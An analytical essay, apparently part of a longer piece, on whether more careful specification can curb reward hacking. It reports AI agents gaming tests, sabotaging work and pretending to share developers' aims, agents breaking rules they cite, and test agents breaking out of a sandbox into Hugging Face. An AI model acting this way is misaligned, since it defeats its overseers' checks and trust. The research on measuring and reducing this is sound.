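In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on the doctor's diagnosis. Epic had money and medical data, but the flaw still became clear only when the tool was in use.

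Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why some industries learn from failures faster than others. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the cause, and the company faces consequences. Cruise lost its license to operate and fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo. With social media feeds, researchers still dispute which harms the ranking algorithms cause, so companies have had less reason to change them. If this is right, a large budget should reduce gaming much more in transport than in feeds, because only transport companies are reliably held responsible for their failures.

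Dangerous failures also limit how fast a team can learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, improved by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it took more than two decades because developers could put the cars into harder conditions only gradually.

Even a failure that harms nobody can have lasting effects. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned reward hacks in real coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly, with some sabotaging work or pretending to share their developers' aims. Patching the environment keeps later training from rewarding the hack, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned.

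### Models that write and audit specifications

Language models can supply specification effort more cheaply than people can. In the kind of audit that *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* covers, one model writes wrong programs that pass the tests, another writes new tests to block them, and a third judges whether the new tests work. The researchers also ran the judged tests. A new test counts only if the correct fix passes it and the exploit fails it, so a mistaken judge can't approve a useless test unnoticed. This safeguard requires a correct fix to compare with, and a clinic has no such reference answer.

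The same advance in language models also strengthens the agents that train on the specifications. If a new model lets auditors close two thirds of the loopholes but makes each remaining one three times as easy to find, λ does not change. Having the same model as auditor and agent may help, since the auditor will tend to find what the agent would find. But an audit may last an hour, while training can make millions of attempts and reinforces whichever ones score.

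*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, in which automated designers wrote robot rewards that produced high scores but odd movements, calls language models "aggressive reward seekers". It hypothesizes that stronger designers will widen the gap between a policy's score and how natural its behavior looks, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The paper's limited evidence is consistent with this. After trying 24 configurations, the BIRD researchers built two methods that ranked first and second on benchmark scores, but neither produced consistently successful and natural behavior on the humanoid and care tasks. A direct test would run the same search with weaker and stronger language models and compare the gaps.

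The word "unless" makes the forecast depend on what people choose to measure. Someone who holds the specifier reading can accept the hypothesis and reply that the score should include naturalness. That may be hard, because the study's two raters often disagreed about what looked natural. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions and warn against relying on model judges alone to approve improvements.

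### Systems that understand the task

Unlike the agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners, a language model has a concept of a race. One might therefore expect it to fill gaps in its instructions as a sensible employee would, and some gaming to disappear with no extra effort from specifiers.

Understanding what people want removes one cause of gaming but not the incentive, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks the model recognizes as unwanted. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* was an early forecast of this. It describes an imaginary system called Alex that learns to "knowingly violate human intent in order to increase reward", and argues that several of the most obvious safety measures would not prevent this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, published in September 2026 by MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about AI, describes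 this kind of behavior in current agents. They sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while citing those instructions in their written reasoning. MIRI gives no overall rate.

The reasoning does not always show bad faith. MIRI quotes a finding by a researcher named Thaman that models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward hacking episodes, which suggested that they often regard an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Clearer instructions might prevent some of those episodes, but they can't do much about an agent that cites a rule and then breaks it. A defender of the specifier reading can still reply that if no check enforced the rule, it wasn't really part of the specification, because the agent wasn't penalized for breaking it.

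*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests a way for such habits to spread. If rewards are wrong on some fraction of training tasks, training reinforces hacking on those tasks, and the model may carry it over to others. Even if 98 percent of 10,000 tasks are sound, the other 200 can reinforce hacking. The toy model leaves this out because it treats every specification separately. If the habit does carry over, loopholes in one team's tasks can undermine another team's careful work.

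### What the forecasters expect

Optimists tend to argue that gaming will stay manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a boat-racing agent that circles for points typical of agents that learn to maximize a single objective over a long period. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations. Few customers would keep paying for a service that failed this way.

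They also argue that organizations trust a system with important decisions only after it has succeeded at small tasks, where one that takes commands too literally would fail. In their example, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned long before they let it make important decisions.

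Narayanan and Kapoor's position is milder than the strong specifier reading. They expect specification to take up a growing share of human work, and they compare it to outsourcing software, where saying exactly what you want is a surprisingly large part of the effort. They don't claim that loopholes run out, and their forecast could hold even if gaming remains common, provided that it shows up early and does little damage.

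Their argument is most vulnerable on that condition. They concede that testers have missed failures that seem extremely obvious in hindsight. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to chat for more than a handful of turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. These are two of the richest companies in the world, so money alone evidently isn't enough to foresee such failures. But neither application was very consequential, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect early failures to occur in applications like these.

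Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment when the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and judged in its August report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework and are expanding it into a book for 2027. They also co-authored a 2026 paper on evaluating agents. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they think developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Measuring it separately would make their forecast easier to check, since an agent that usually does the task but occasionally games it can have high average accuracy.

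David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton are optimistic for a different reason. In "The Era of Experience", they expect agents that act in the world to have "no shortage of grounded signals" from which people can build rewards. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their paper, rejects its plan for keeping such agents aligned with human aims. A large supply of signals helps a specifier who knows which ones to use, but the boat's steady supply of points was the wrong signal to reward.

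Among the pessimists, Dharna and colleagues think that models trained on internet-scale data haven't resolved the old problems and can "supercharge" them. But they also expect the same optimization to speed up science if people supply well-chosen objectives, rigorous verification and their own judgment. These conditions are demanding, but meeting them depends on the specifiers.

*Your AIs don't do what you want* (2026) reports more than three thousand cases of reward hacking in ordinary use, some of which cost thousands of dollars. It attributes the modest losses to the modest tasks people now give these models, and predicts more frequent and more serious cases unless developers act. It also quotes a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that 40 percent of business applications will include specialized AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent a year earlier. On those figures,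 the number of cases could rise eightfold with no change in how often each agent cheats, so a longer list of incidents wouldn't favor either reading.

### Measurements that would separate the readings

A more informative measure is the number of new exploits per unit of added training after an audit. A team would audit its environments, train on them, and patch each new exploit after recording the training step at which it appeared. New-exploit counts such as 40, 12, 3 and 1 over four equal stretches of training would support the specifier reading, while counts such as 40, 25, 24 and 26 would favor the optimizer reading.

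The training run in *Avalon-M1* comes close to this. Its developers audited the environments before they started, but found that "the real test came during training", as increasingly capable agents pursued reward. They merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Some closed real loopholes, such as coding tasks that left the correct solution in the project's version history, where an agent could look it up, or that revealed the names of hidden tests. Other fixes repaired broken tasks, such as problems with no text. To tell whether exploits became rarer toward the end of the run, we would need a dated list of the loopholes alone and the amount of training done by each date.

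*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) holds the specification fixed and changes the optimizer by giving identical tasks to two related DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more than DeepSeek-V3. The benchmark also tests ways of hardening the environment against hacks. A fair comparison would run both models in both the original and hardened environments. If hardening brought R1-Zero down to V3's level, that would suggest that more careful specification can offset this much extra optimization. If R1-Zero still hacked far more, the optimizer reading would look better, at least for that amount of hardening.

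Researchers could also randomly assign several teams 10, 100 or 1,000 hours to specify the same task, then train the same strong optimizer on every version. The results would show whether gaming keeps falling with effort or levels off, and at what rate. Repeating this with one task that has exact rules and one that doesn't would test the incompleteness reading, which predicts that extra hours reduce gaming much less on the second task.

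The number of loopholes is harder to observe, but a method biologists use to count fish in a lake might work here. Two audit teams search the same specification independently. If one finds 12 loopholes, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's loopholes. If it found half of all the loopholes, there are about 20, and the two teams together have found 16. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same things, which is likely when they have similar training or use the same language model to search.
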